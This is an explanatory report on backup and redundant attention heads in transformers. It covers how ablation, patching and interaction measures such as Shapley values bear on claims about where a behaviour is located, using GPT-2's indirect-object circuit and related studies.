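# Redundant and backup attention heads in transformers, and what they mean for claims about where a behaviour is located

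## What do ablations measure, and what is a localization claim?

Attention heads are components of transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models. Some heads are redundant because other heads do the same work. A backup head contributes more to a behaviour when the heads that normally produce it stop working. Both kinds of head matter most to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which parts of a network produce a given behaviour, and how. Researchers often disable one part of a model and treat the drop in performance as a measure of that part's importance. If another part already does the same work or takes it over, the drop is small and the disabled part looks unimportant.

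Most experiments on this problem use GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, and other open models with up to about 12 billion parameters. The largest models in use today are much bigger, and researchers mostly don't know how far the results apply to them.

### Inside a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities.

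Between the tokens and the logits lies a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stack in terms of a residual stream. This is a vector at each token position, hundreds of numbers long in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, that starts as an encoding of the token and grows by addition. Each layer has an attention part with output a and a feed-forward part, the MLP, with output m:

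xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here xₗ is the residual stream after layer l. Every component reads from this running sum and adds to it. A later component can erase an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

The attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel, and aₗ is the sum of their outputs. Heads move information between positions, while MLP layers work on one position at a time. At each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones (its attention pattern), takes the weighted average of what it reads from them, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Separate sets of learned parameters determine where the head attends and what it copies. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

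After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream to a standard size and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix to get the logits. Normalization divides by a number that depends on the whole stream, so removing one component changes the scale of all the others. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) hold that number at its value from the intact run, so each component's effect on a logit is linear and the effects add up.

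### The indirect object task

Much of the work on backup heads goes back to a single task, indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. One simple solution is to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

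The usual measure of success is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The logit difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 of these prompts, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because that probability also depends on how likely the next word is to be a name.

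Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to other measures, partly for this reason and partly because it follows the additive structure of the residual stream. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. But the logit difference can rise either because the right answer's logit increases or because the wrong answer's decreases, so they advise checking the two logits separately.

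Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit, a subset of the model's parts that carries out the task, with 26 heads in seven groups. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend back to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat. Induction Heads, which rely on Previous Token Heads in earlier layers, supply much the same signal by another route. Four S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) bring the signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from "John". Three Name Mover Heads then attend to "Mary" and copy that name towards the output. Two Negative Name Mover Heads lower the margin by suppressing the name they attend to, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. The remaining eight, the Backup Name Mover Heads, take over the copying when the three Name Movers are disabled. The circuit covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the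 MLP layers running throughout, and the task needs those too.

### Ways of removing a part

Ablating a component means replacing its output with a value that carries no information about the task, then running the rest of the model. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation with its output on one other prompt.

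The choice of replacement matters because zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average output of an earlier one as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and used means instead. They averaged over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names, so the replacement still carried the information that a name stands in a certain place, but not which name it was or that one of them occurred twice. Averaging over IOI prompts would have preserved the repetition, because every IOI prompt repeats a name. McGrath and colleagues used resample ablation with 15 alternative prompts, since the effect of any single replacement varies a good deal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat all three kinds of ablation as points on one scale, the amount of task signal removed, with none of them controlling that amount.

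Resample ablation has a counterpart that runs in the opposite direction. Suppose the clean prompt is the one above, and the corrupted prompt is the same sentence but ending with "Mary gave a drink to", so that the right answer becomes "John". Noising runs the model on the clean prompt and inserts one activation (a component's output) from the corrupted run, to test whether this disrupts the original answer. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and inserts one activation from the clean run, to test whether this restores the original answer. Both methods detect only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. They miss a head that only signals "a name comes next", because its output is the same on both prompts.

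Denoising can also credit a component with work done by an earlier one. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Denoising only the neuron restores the answer, because the neuron's clean value already includes the information the head copied. Denoising has no effect when applied only to the head, whereas noising identifies both components.

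### Direct and total effect

When a researcher ablates a head and lets every later component recompute, the change in the logit difference is the head's total effect. The direct effect counts only what the head adds to the final sum, not its influence on later components. This report calls the direct effect on the logit difference the head's direct contribution.

There are two common ways to measure a head's direct effect on the logits. One is to project the head's output onto the difference between the unembedding vectors for "Mary" and "John", with the normalization scale fixed. The other is path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced. They replaced one head's output, froze all the other heads at their original values, and recomputed the MLP layers and the logits. Their "direct" effect therefore includes the head's effect through later MLPs, so it is not quite the same quantity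 as the projection.

McGrath and colleagues compared the direct and total effects of whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using a factual recall task. For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one, because ablating a component removes its own contribution and may also break later parts that depended on it.

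Suppose a head contributes 2.0 to the margin, but ablating it lowers the margin by only 0.6. Changes elsewhere in the network have then made up the other 1.4. These changes are called self-repair. An ablation therefore measures how the model performs without a part after everything downstream has responded to its removal, which is different from how much the part contributed.

### Three things "located here" can mean

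A localization claim attributes a behaviour to a named set of components, as in "the Name Mover Heads copy the answer". It can mean that the components are necessary (the behaviour fails without them), that they are sufficient (they produce the behaviour when the other candidates contribute nothing), or that no other components produce the behaviour. A set of components can meet any one of these standards and fail the others.

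The Name Movers show that heads can clearly contribute to a behaviour without being necessary for it. In a recent replication, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that ablating all three changed a margin of 2.57 by only 0.28. Yet in the intact model, these heads attend to the right name, copy it, and have the largest positive direct effects of any heads.

To test whether their circuit was sufficient, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it and found that it kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. A circuit that reproduces the behaviour on its own is called faithful, but other parts of the model may be able to produce the behaviour too. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. Each circuit is faithful, but a researcher who identifies only one will wrongly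 predict that removing it destroys the behaviour. Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if removing parts of it also has the same effect as removing them from the full model, and a faithful circuit may fail this test.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that published claims often conflate these meanings. In a pilot study, they annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings. They say an ablation or patching experiment shows that a particular intervention changes a particular measure, on average, over the prompts tested, but not that the components are *the* mechanism, since other pathways may work equally well.

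Joshi and colleagues are stricter about necessity than Heimersheim and Nanda, who treat noising as the test of what is necessary and denoising as the test of what is sufficient. For Joshi and colleagues, necessity means that a particular output would have been different without this part, and average effects do not establish that. They still recommend running both tests as a practical step. The gap between the two positions looks smaller for neural networks than it would be in a field like medicine, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the part ablated. The researcher must still choose a replacement value and decide whether the rest of the network should be free to respond. Because of self-repair, the answer depends heavily on both choices.

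### Two interchangeable parts

Suppose a model has two parts, A and B, and either one is enough to produce the right answer. Ablating one alone changes nothing, because the other still produces the answer. A researcher who tests one part at a time will conclude that neither matters, although ablating both destroys the behaviour.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as an OR gate and contrast it with an AND gate, where the model needs both parts:

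| Arrangement | Noise A alone | Noise A and B together | Denoise A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough (OR) | Nothing changes | Behaviour fails | Behaviour returns |
| The model needs both (AND) | Behaviour fails | Behaviour fails | Nothing changes |

Noising one part at a time misses interchangeable parts, and denoising one at a time misses parts that depend on each other. Such interactions also complicate the definition of importance. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, note that an influential set of criteria for faithful explanations assumes that removing part A has the same effect whether or not part B is present. Where that assumption fails, A's importance is defined only for a given state of B.

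The MLP layers of GPT-2 small may be a real case of redundancy. Wang and colleagues found that the model still performed IOI well after they ablated any single MLP layer other than the first, but could no longer do the task when they ablated all the later MLP layers together. This is weak evidence for redundancy, because eleven small losses can also add up to a large one without any layer compensating for another.

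Because heads' outputs are summed, interchangeable heads need not behave like an OR gate. Suppose heads A and B each add 2 to the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one, for a total of 4. Ablating A reduces the logit difference to 2, but the right name still has the higher logit, so accuracy doesn't change. Now suppose A adds 4 and B adds nothing unless A fails, in which case B adds 4. Ablating either head alone then leaves even the logit difference unchanged. As Gong and colleagues observe, single ablations in this case underestimate A because B compensates for its loss, and underestimate B because it contributes nothing while A is intact.

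Reliability engineers call these two arrangements hot and cold spares. In *Advanced Fault Tree Applications Using HARP* (Dugan, Bavuso and Boyd, 1993), a hot spare runs all the time alongside the active unit, while a cold spare has no power until a unit fails. By analogy, a hot spare in a transformer is a head that already does the same work as the primary heads while they run, and a cold spare is a head that does almost nothing until they fail.

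## How were backup heads discovered?

Evidence that transformers have more attention heads than they need came from machine translation, three years before anyone described a backup head. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) studied what a model gains from having many heads in each layer. They switched off heads in trained models at test time and measured how much worse the models performed.

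### Removing heads one at a time

Michel and colleagues' main model translated English into French. An encoder read the English sentence and a decoder wrote the French one. The encoder had 96 attention heads, 16 in each of six layers. They multiplied one head's output by zero (zero ablation) and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The intact model scored 36.05.

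Removing a single head changed the score significantly (p < 0.01) for only 8 of the 96 heads, and in half of those cases the score went up. The largest loss from removing any one head was 0.53 points. About one of the 96 tests should pass that significance threshold by chance, so the true number may be lower than 8. The few large effects were probably not due to chance, because the effects of removing each head on a second set of sentences, from a different source, correlated with the first results at above 0.5.

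Michel and colleagues found much the same in BERT, a model with 144 heads that they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Removing a single head usually changed accuracy little.

Michel and colleagues then removed every head in a layer except one, leaving the other layers intact. In most layers a single head was enough. The clearest exception was the last layer through which the decoder reads the encoder's output, where keeping only the best head lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU points. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they chose the best head on the same data they used for scoring. When they chose it on separate data, they saw no significant loss in half of the translation model's layers and in all of BERT's.

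Both models performed badly when they lost most of their heads at once, which should not have happened if most heads did nothing. Michel and colleagues removed heads from all layers together, starting with those to which the model's error was least sensitive. The translation model lost about 20% of its heads, and BERT about 40%, before performance fell noticeably. Removing more heads made it fall sharply. Ordering the heads by how much damage removing each one alone had done worked less well.

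Michel and colleagues called a head redundant "given the rest of the model" if the model performed about as well without it. A head can meet that definition for several reasons. Another head may already be doing the same job, or may take it over only when the first head is removed. The head may also do very little on that test set, or matter in only one sentence in fifty, in which case removing it would barely change the average BLEU score. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a task where they know what each head contributes.

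### Knocking out the Name Movers

Wang and colleagues had such a task in 2022. Working backwards from the output of GPT-2 small with path patching, they found three Name Mover Heads: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero). Each type of head in their circuit seemed to come in several copies, so they ablated all three Name Movers at once to check whether they had missed any.

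The model could still do the task, which surprised the researchers. The logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18 if it started at their usual average of 3.56.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the path patching experiment on the model without its Name Movers. Heads that had made small positive contributions before the knockout were now the main ones. Both Negative Name Mover Heads now suppressed the right answer less, and one of them, 10.7, had begun to support it. McDougall and colleagues later showed in *Copy Suppression* (2023) that these two heads attend to both names about equally once they stop receiving the Name Movers' signal about the answer. The recovery therefore came partly from heads that took over the copying and partly from the negative heads suppressing the answer less.

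When choosing which heads to call backups, Wang and colleagues left out several S-Inhibition Heads that also had a positive direct effect after the knockout, because these already had a place in the circuit. From the others, they kept the eight heads that affected the logit difference by more than 2%. They describe this choice as arbitrary, and a lower threshold could have included more heads. They add that the exact selection made little difference to how the circuit behaved.

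The name "Backup Name Mover" fits only half of the eight well:

- Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like Name Movers. They attend to the right name and copy it.
- Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend to both names equally and copy both.
- Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and mostly writes that name, which is the wrong answer.
- Head 9.7 attends to the second "John". Wang and colleagues describe it in one place as copying that name and in another as writing negatively.

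It is unclear how head 11.2 could help, since a head that promotes the wrong name should lower the margin. One possible explanation is that path patching also measures effects through later MLP layers, while the copying test measures only what the head itself writes. Wang and colleagues did not examine the differences among the eight heads in depth.

This matters because later work uses the list as a reference standard. Gong and colleagues, for example, grade methods for finding backups by how highly they rank these eight heads among the 141 that are not Name Movers. They also built a second list without removing any heads, by looking for heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact model. Three of the five heads they found were among Wang's eight, and the other two, 11.1 and 11.6, were new. The five as a group passed further tests for backup behaviour,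 so the original list is probably incomplete.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not settle the cause. Whether the backups respond to a failure at all is also disputed. Ahmad and colleagues could reach ten IOI heads with their intervention, and seven of these followed a fixed rule that already applied before any ablation.

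### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the next major result in a larger model, using a different task. They had set out to automate ablation studies. While studying how a network changes under repeated ablations, they found that other layers made up for the ones they removed.

McGrath and colleagues gave their 32-layer Chinchilla model 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is "baseball". Unlike IOI prompts, these have no natural wrong answer to compare against, so they tracked the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token minus the average logit over the whole vocabulary.

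The experiment had four steps:

1. Run the intact model and record the direct effect of every attention layer and every MLP layer on that logit.
2. Replace the whole output of one layer, at the last token, with its output on another prompt, and let everything after it recompute.
3. Record all the direct effects again, averaged over the replacement prompts.
4. Add up the changes in the layers that come after the ablated one.

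Written out, the compensation for ablating layer m is

C(m) = Σ (dₗ′ − dₗ)

where dₗ is the direct effect of a layer in the intact run, dₗ′ is its direct effect after the ablation, and the sum runs over every later attention and MLP layer. A positive total means that the later layers support the answer more than they did before.

In the examples that McGrath and colleagues show, ablating an attention layer such as layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off, though they admit the name doesn't fit very well, since sometimes only one layer compensates and the total effect still falls. Many of the later MLP layers had been pushing the top token down, and they pushed less after the ablation.

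Across all prompts, compensation closely tracked the ablated layer's direct effect only in the middle and later-middle layers. Early attention layers have almost no direct effect on the output, and the last ones have few layers after them that can compensate. The match was closest at layer 23, where compensation explained 92% of the variance.

That 92% measures how predictable the response was, not how much of the damage the network repaired. On prompts where layer 23 had contributed more, the later layers compensated more, in a nearly constant proportion. That proportion is the slope of the line, which was below one for every attention layer past layer 13, so the repair was never complete on average. McGrath and colleagues estimate that compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where it was strongest.

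The result is weaker evidence for backup heads than its name suggests. Removing all the heads in an attention layer at once doesn't reveal which ones mattered or which later heads took over. Attention layers accounted for more of the compensation after early ablations, but at layer 23, where the study found its tightest correlation, almost all of it came from MLP layers that suppressed the answer less. That correlation therefore has little to do with heads replacing other heads.

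The study showed that self-repair is not limited to one small model and one kind of sentence. It also ruled out dropout as a general explanation, because this model was trained without it.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Both of these studies used narrow sets of prompts, and one of them removed entire layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether models compensate for the removal of single heads on the kind of text they see in training. They ran GPT-2 models, Pythia models and Llama-7B on text from The Pile, a large public collection of documents. They used a million tokens for the Pythia models and the two smaller GPT-2 models.

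At each token they replaced one head's output with its output on unrelated text, and measured the change in the logit of the correct next token. They then subtracted the change in the head's own direct effect:

self-repair = Δlogit − Δ(direct effect of the head)

The replacement usually adds almost nothing to the correct token's logit, so for a head that had added 0.5, the last term is about −0.5. If the logit falls by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If it falls by 0.8, self-repair is −0.3, so later components performed worse without the head. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and do not count it as repair.

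Most heads do little on most tokens, so an average over all text would mainly reflect cases where there was nothing to repair. Rushing and Nanda therefore also ranked the tokens by each head's direct effect and averaged over the top 2%. When a head contributes this much, other components probably support the same token, so the amount of repair may differ in the rest of the text.

Many heads in the later layers of these models showed self-repair. It appeared even in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no later attention or MLP layer can respond and only the final normalization can change. Ablating a head still did some damage on average, so repair was usually partial. In informal observations, induction heads and previous-token heads did not seem to be repaired.

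Compensation varied widely around these averages, even for a single head. On some tokens, later components made up for almost none of the head's lost contribution, and on others they made up for more than all of it, so the model sometimes did better without the head. Some heads showed no clear relation between their contribution and the effect of removing them. One of these was head 20.14 in Pythia-410M, although it had sizeable direct effects. Rushing and Nanda had suspected that the weak correlations in the Hydra study came from removing whole layers, which is a drastic change, but they also found weak correlations when they removed single heads.

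Rushing and Nanda conclude that a rule such as "late heads are 70% repaired" is false. McGrath's 70% can still hold as an average for the middle layers of one model on factual prompts, but it can't be used to correct the measured effect of a particular head. Rushing and Nanda give no overall percentage. Dividing the repair by the direct effect produces extreme values when the direct effect is close to zero, and a few of these can dominate an average.

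Partial repair is a limited problem for finding circuits because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so an important head can lose part of its measured effect and still stand out. Rushing and Nanda warn that relying on measured effects fails when repair is nearly complete, or when it varies so much between heads that borderline ones fall on the wrong side of a cutoff. The Name Movers are close to the first case, though measurements differ on how close.

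### Was the drop 5% or 11%?

When Gong and colleagues repeated the Name Mover knockout in 2026, the margin fell by about 11%, roughly twice the percentage that Wang and colleagues had reported. The two experiments differed in more than one way:

| | Wang and colleagues | Gong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement value | Average output on three-name sentences from the same template | Zero |
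| Prompts | 15 templates, with either name first | One template, with the right name first |
| Intact logit difference | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Logit difference lost | 5%, or about 0.18 | 11%, or 0.28 |

The replacement value can't explain the whole gap between 5% and 11%, because the two margins differ by almost a full logit before anything is ablated. That difference probably comes from the prompts. It also inflates the second percentage, since a loss of 0.28 from a margin of 3.56 would be only 8%. The lower starting margin therefore accounts for about half of the gap.

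The remaining gap in the logit difference lost is about 0.10, which is small compared with the ordinary variation in these measurements. Gong and colleagues ran the knockout on four samples of 96 prompts, and the margin after removal had a standard deviation of 0.11 between samples. In another experiment, they scaled the three heads' outputs down to zero in steps. The final step is the same intervention as the knockout, but here the margin fell from 2.58 to 2.36, a loss of 9%.

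Zero ablation might account for what remains, but it could push the result in either direction. It removes the constant part of a head's output, which Wang's averages keep, so it could do more damage. But ablation also often shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalization then scales up whatever is left, which hides some of the damage. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found this boost on 91% of the tokens they examined with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. This effect should make the loss look smaller under zero ablation.

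Gong and colleagues tried mean ablation, but they report only how well their method then ranked the backup heads, not what happened to the margin. Their averages also differed from Wang's because they pooled all token positions in ordinary IOI prompts. To settle the question, someone would have to run both replacement values on both sets of prompts. For now, the ablation method and sampling variation could each explain part of the gap.

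Both figures are small compared with what the Name Movers contribute. In Gong's intact model, their direct contributions add up to 2.52, almost as much as the entire margin of 2.57. Removing them lowered the margin by only 0.28, so the rest of the network made up nearly 90% of their contribution. The combined direct contribution of the eight backups on Wang's list rose from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11. That of the other 133 heads, which include the Negative Name Movers, rose from −0.77 to +0.39, a gain of 1.16, so about half of the heads' compensation came from outside Wang's list.

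## What does superadditive damage show?

A redundant head looks unimportant when a researcher removes it alone, so evidence of redundancy has to come from removing several heads together. Gong and colleagues found that removing the three Name Movers along with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. This excess damage suggests that the heads were compensating for each other, but it can also appear when they weren't. Its meaning depends on the direction of the experiment and on the measure of performance.

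### Damage from removing a set

Let Y(S) be the model's performance, normally its logit difference, after a researcher removes the set of components S. Y(∅) is the performance of the intact model. The damage from removing S is

D(S) = Y(∅) − Y(S)

This is negative if the model does better without S. For two components A and B, the pairwise interaction is the joint damage minus the two single damages:

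I(A,B) = D(A,B) − D(A) − D(B)

Damage is superadditive if the interaction is positive, subadditive if it is negative, and additive if it is zero. Rearranging the terms makes the meaning clearer:

I(A,B) = [D(A,B) − D(B)] − D(A)

The bracket is the harm from removing A after B has been removed. A positive interaction therefore means that A matters more without B and, by symmetry, vice versa.

### Parts that replace each other and parts that need each other

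In this example, a behaviour scores 1 if it works and 0 if it fails, and only A and B affect it. Noising measures damage, and denoising measures recovery, which is the rise in performance above the corrupted run. The interaction for recovery is the joint recovery minus the sum of the two single recoveries, the same form as for damage.

| Arrangement | Experiment | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction |
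|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough (OR) | Noising | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| | Denoising | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| The model needs both (AND) | Noising | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| | Denoising | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Each part supplies half (additive) | Noising | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| | Denoising | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The word "superadditive" is ambiguous unless the direction is stated, because the same OR pair is superadditive under noising and subadditive under denoising. Superadditive damage means that the parts can substitute for each other, while superadditive recovery means that they need each other.

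In this two-part model, corrupting only A leaves the model in the same state as restoring only B, so the noising and denoising interactions are exact opposites. A real model has many other parts, which are clean during noising and corrupted during denoising. The two interactions can then differ in size and need not have opposite signs, so a researcher has to run both experiments.

An informal experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small open model, showed superadditive recovery. The clean prompt named four fruits and then repeated three of them, leaving the model to supply the fourth, "Mango". The missing fruit in the corrupted prompt was "Orange". Restoring either head 4 or head 9 of layer 12 alone recovered 17.2% of the difference in margin between the two prompts. Restoring both recovered 74.8%, more than twice the 34.4% sum of their separate effects.

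On this prompt, each head's effect seems to depend on the other head. The two run in parallel in the same layer, so neither can read the other's output, and a later component must combine what they write. Yet zeroing all 16 heads of that layer in the clean run left 92.6% of the margin. Two heads can apparently depend on each other even when the rest of the model can produce most of the margin without them, although a single pair of prompts is weak evidence.

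Parts that need each other often form a chain. If B only passes on a signal from A, removing either one breaks the chain, and removing the other as well does little more harm. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in the IOI circuit, where the S-Inhibition Heads rely on earlier heads to detect the repeated name. Damage was subadditive in all 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition Head and one of those earlier heads.

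These readings of the sign assume that both parts help. Suppose A adds 2 to the margin, and B subtracts 1 but only while A is working. The intact margin is 1. Removing A lowers it to 0, removing B raises it to 2, and removing both lowers it to 0. The damage is 1 from removing A, −1 from removing B, and 1 from removing both, so the interaction is +1 even though B does not substitute for A. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found positive interactions of this kind in all eight pairs of S-Inhibition and Negative Name Mover Heads.

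### Looking for the three arrangements in GPT-2

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for AND, OR and additive arrangements in GPT-2 small. They worked with edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a particular later component. They labelled an edge AND if they found it only by noising, OR if they found it only by denoising, and ADDER if they found it both ways.

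To check the labels on the IOI task, they removed one or two edges leading into the same component and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. Removing two AND edges had about the same effect as removing one. Removing one OR edge had little effect. Removing two ADDER edges had a much larger effect than removing one. The OR edges into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same function, as one would expect if they were substitutes, while the AND edges typically came from heads with different functions.

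The labels depend on how many edges each search keeps. If noising keeps many more than denoising, some ADDER edges are labelled AND, so Chen and colleagues matched the number of edges the two searches kept. The share of each type also varied with the search algorithm. A greedy search, which tests edges one after another, found nearly equal numbers of all three types, while a method that learns which edges to keep found far more ADDER edges. The shares may reflect the algorithm as much as the model.

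OR arrangements also cause searches to find circuits that are faithful but incomplete. A faithful circuit needs only one edge from each OR group, so a search that favours small, faithful circuits will discard the substitutes. Chen and colleagues count a circuit as complete if removing it from the model destroys the behaviour, so a complete circuit must include every edge in each OR group. Their test is simpler than the one Wang and colleagues proposed.

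### Two papers that use the words differently

Some recent papers interpret these signs the opposite way. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. For two kinds of sycophancy, it found that removing ten heads together did 1.27 to 1.48 times as much damage as the sum from removing each head alone. It takes this as evidence of "cross-head dependencies", but superadditive damage normally points to heads that can substitute for one another.

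*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a small transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. It treats joint damage below the sum of the individual damages as a sign of redundancy, on the grounds that when one head is missing the other partly compensates. But such compensation pushes the joint damage above the sum. A joint effect below the sum would indicate redundancy if the measure were recovery rather than damage.

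The numbers behind that claim also look suspicious. For two heads in the first layer, the single damages add up to 2.244, but the joint damage is only 0.732. The paper's sums for other pairs imply that these heads do 1.51 and 0.73 of damage on their own, so removing both did the same harm as removing only the less damaging one. All four pairs of heads from the same layer show the same pattern, to within rounding. A programming error that switched off only one head in each pair would produce exactly this result, so these pairs are poor evidence for any interaction.

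### Three or more parts

Pairwise tests can miss redundancy entirely. Suppose any one of three heads is enough for a behaviour. Removing one or two of them causes no damage, so every pairwise interaction is zero. Removing all three breaks the behaviour, giving a joint damage of 1.

The Möbius expansion handles this by giving every group of components T its own interaction term:

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|R|) D(R), summed over all subsets R of T

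|T| is the number of components in T. For a pair, this is the formula above. For three components it becomes

I(A,B,C) = D(A,B,C) − D(A,B) − D(A,C) − D(B,C) + D(A) + D(B) + D(C)

Adding up the terms for every non-empty group T inside a set S gives back its damage exactly:

D(S) = Σ I(T)

The term for a single component is the damage from ablating it alone. A set's damage is therefore superadditive if the sum of all its terms for two or more components is positive.

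For the three interchangeable heads, the three-way term is +1 and every other term is zero. If the model instead needs all three heads, each single damage is 1, each pairwise interaction is −1, and the three-way term is 1 − 3 + 3 = +1. The sign of a three-way term therefore can't distinguish substitutes from heads that are all required, but the single and pairwise terms can.

Measuring every term quickly becomes impractical. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Gong and colleagues prove a shortcut for the case where a researcher already knows a set S that matters. For another component u,

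[D(S and u) − D(S)] − D(u) = the sum of every term linking u to members of S

Computing the left side requires only four versions of the model: intact, without u, without S, and without both. It captures interactions of every order but doesn't separate them. Gong and colleagues apply the expansion to the whole vector of logits, so they don't have to choose a wrong answer to compare against.

### What Shapley values average away

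Game theory offers a way to divide joint damage among the parts, the Shapley value. Imagine removing the components one at a time, in every possible order. A component's Shapley value is the average damage it adds at the moment of its removal. As *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) sets out, this is the same as splitting every interaction term equally among its members:

φ(A) = Σ I(T) / |T|, summed over all groups T that contain A

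For the OR pair this gives 0 + ½ = ½, for the AND pair 1 − ½ = ½, and for the additive pair 0.5 + 0 = ½. The Shapley value is nonzero for substitutes, which single ablations score at zero, but it is the same for all three arrangements. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) makes the general point that individual Shapley values can't reveal synergy or redundancy, and that finding them requires the interaction terms.

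*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) applies the idea to attention heads in GPT-2. The 12 heads in one layer form 4,096 subsets, so to limit the computation it keeps only the single and pairwise terms. It then proposes pruning the heads with the lowest scores. For three interchangeable heads, this shortcut would give each head a score of 0 instead of its true Shapley value of ⅓. Pruning by that score could remove all three and break the behaviour.

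*Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) describes the pairwise term as synergy minus redundancy, so the two can cancel. If heads A and B were substitutes on half the prompts and needed each other on the other half, their average interaction could be zero. So it is worth checking how the interaction varies between prompts before calling two heads independent.

### Interactions with the rest of the model

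An interaction can distort the measured effect of a single head too, because the rest of the model acts as the second part. Vaidyanathan and colleagues work this out with causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides an effect among the routes it takes. For a component M, a clean prompt a and a corrupted prompt a′, they compare four runs:

- Y(a), the clean run
- Y(a′), the corrupted run
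- Y(a, M(a′)), the clean run with M's output from the corrupted run (noising)
- Y(a′, M(a)), the corrupted run with M's output from the clean run (denoising)

Noising measures what they call the natural indirect effect, and denoising the pure indirect effect:

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

The difference between them is the interaction between M and its bypass:

NIE = PIE + INT

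INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

The bypass is everything that reaches the residual stream alongside M, including the outputs of earlier layers and of the other heads in its own layer. Every component in a transformer has one, because the stream runs past them all. INT is positive if M does more when its surroundings are clean, and negative if it does less. (Judea Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect, used the name for the quantity called PIE here.)

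The identity is simple algebra. It explains why noising and denoising disagree, but it doesn't show that either is the correct measure of importance. A head that only works alongside others has a PIE near zero, and a head with a substitute has an NIE near zero.

INT is easy to confuse with the interaction between two ablated components, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call xINT and which is the I(A,B) defined above. The two have opposite signs in the simple cases. In the OR pair, performance is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Noising A leaves it at 1, because B still works, and denoising A raises it to 1. So

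INT = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1

xINT = D(A,B) − D(A) − D(B) = 1 − 0 − 0 = +1

| Arrangement | NIE of A | PIE of A | INT of A with its bypass | xINT of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Additive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

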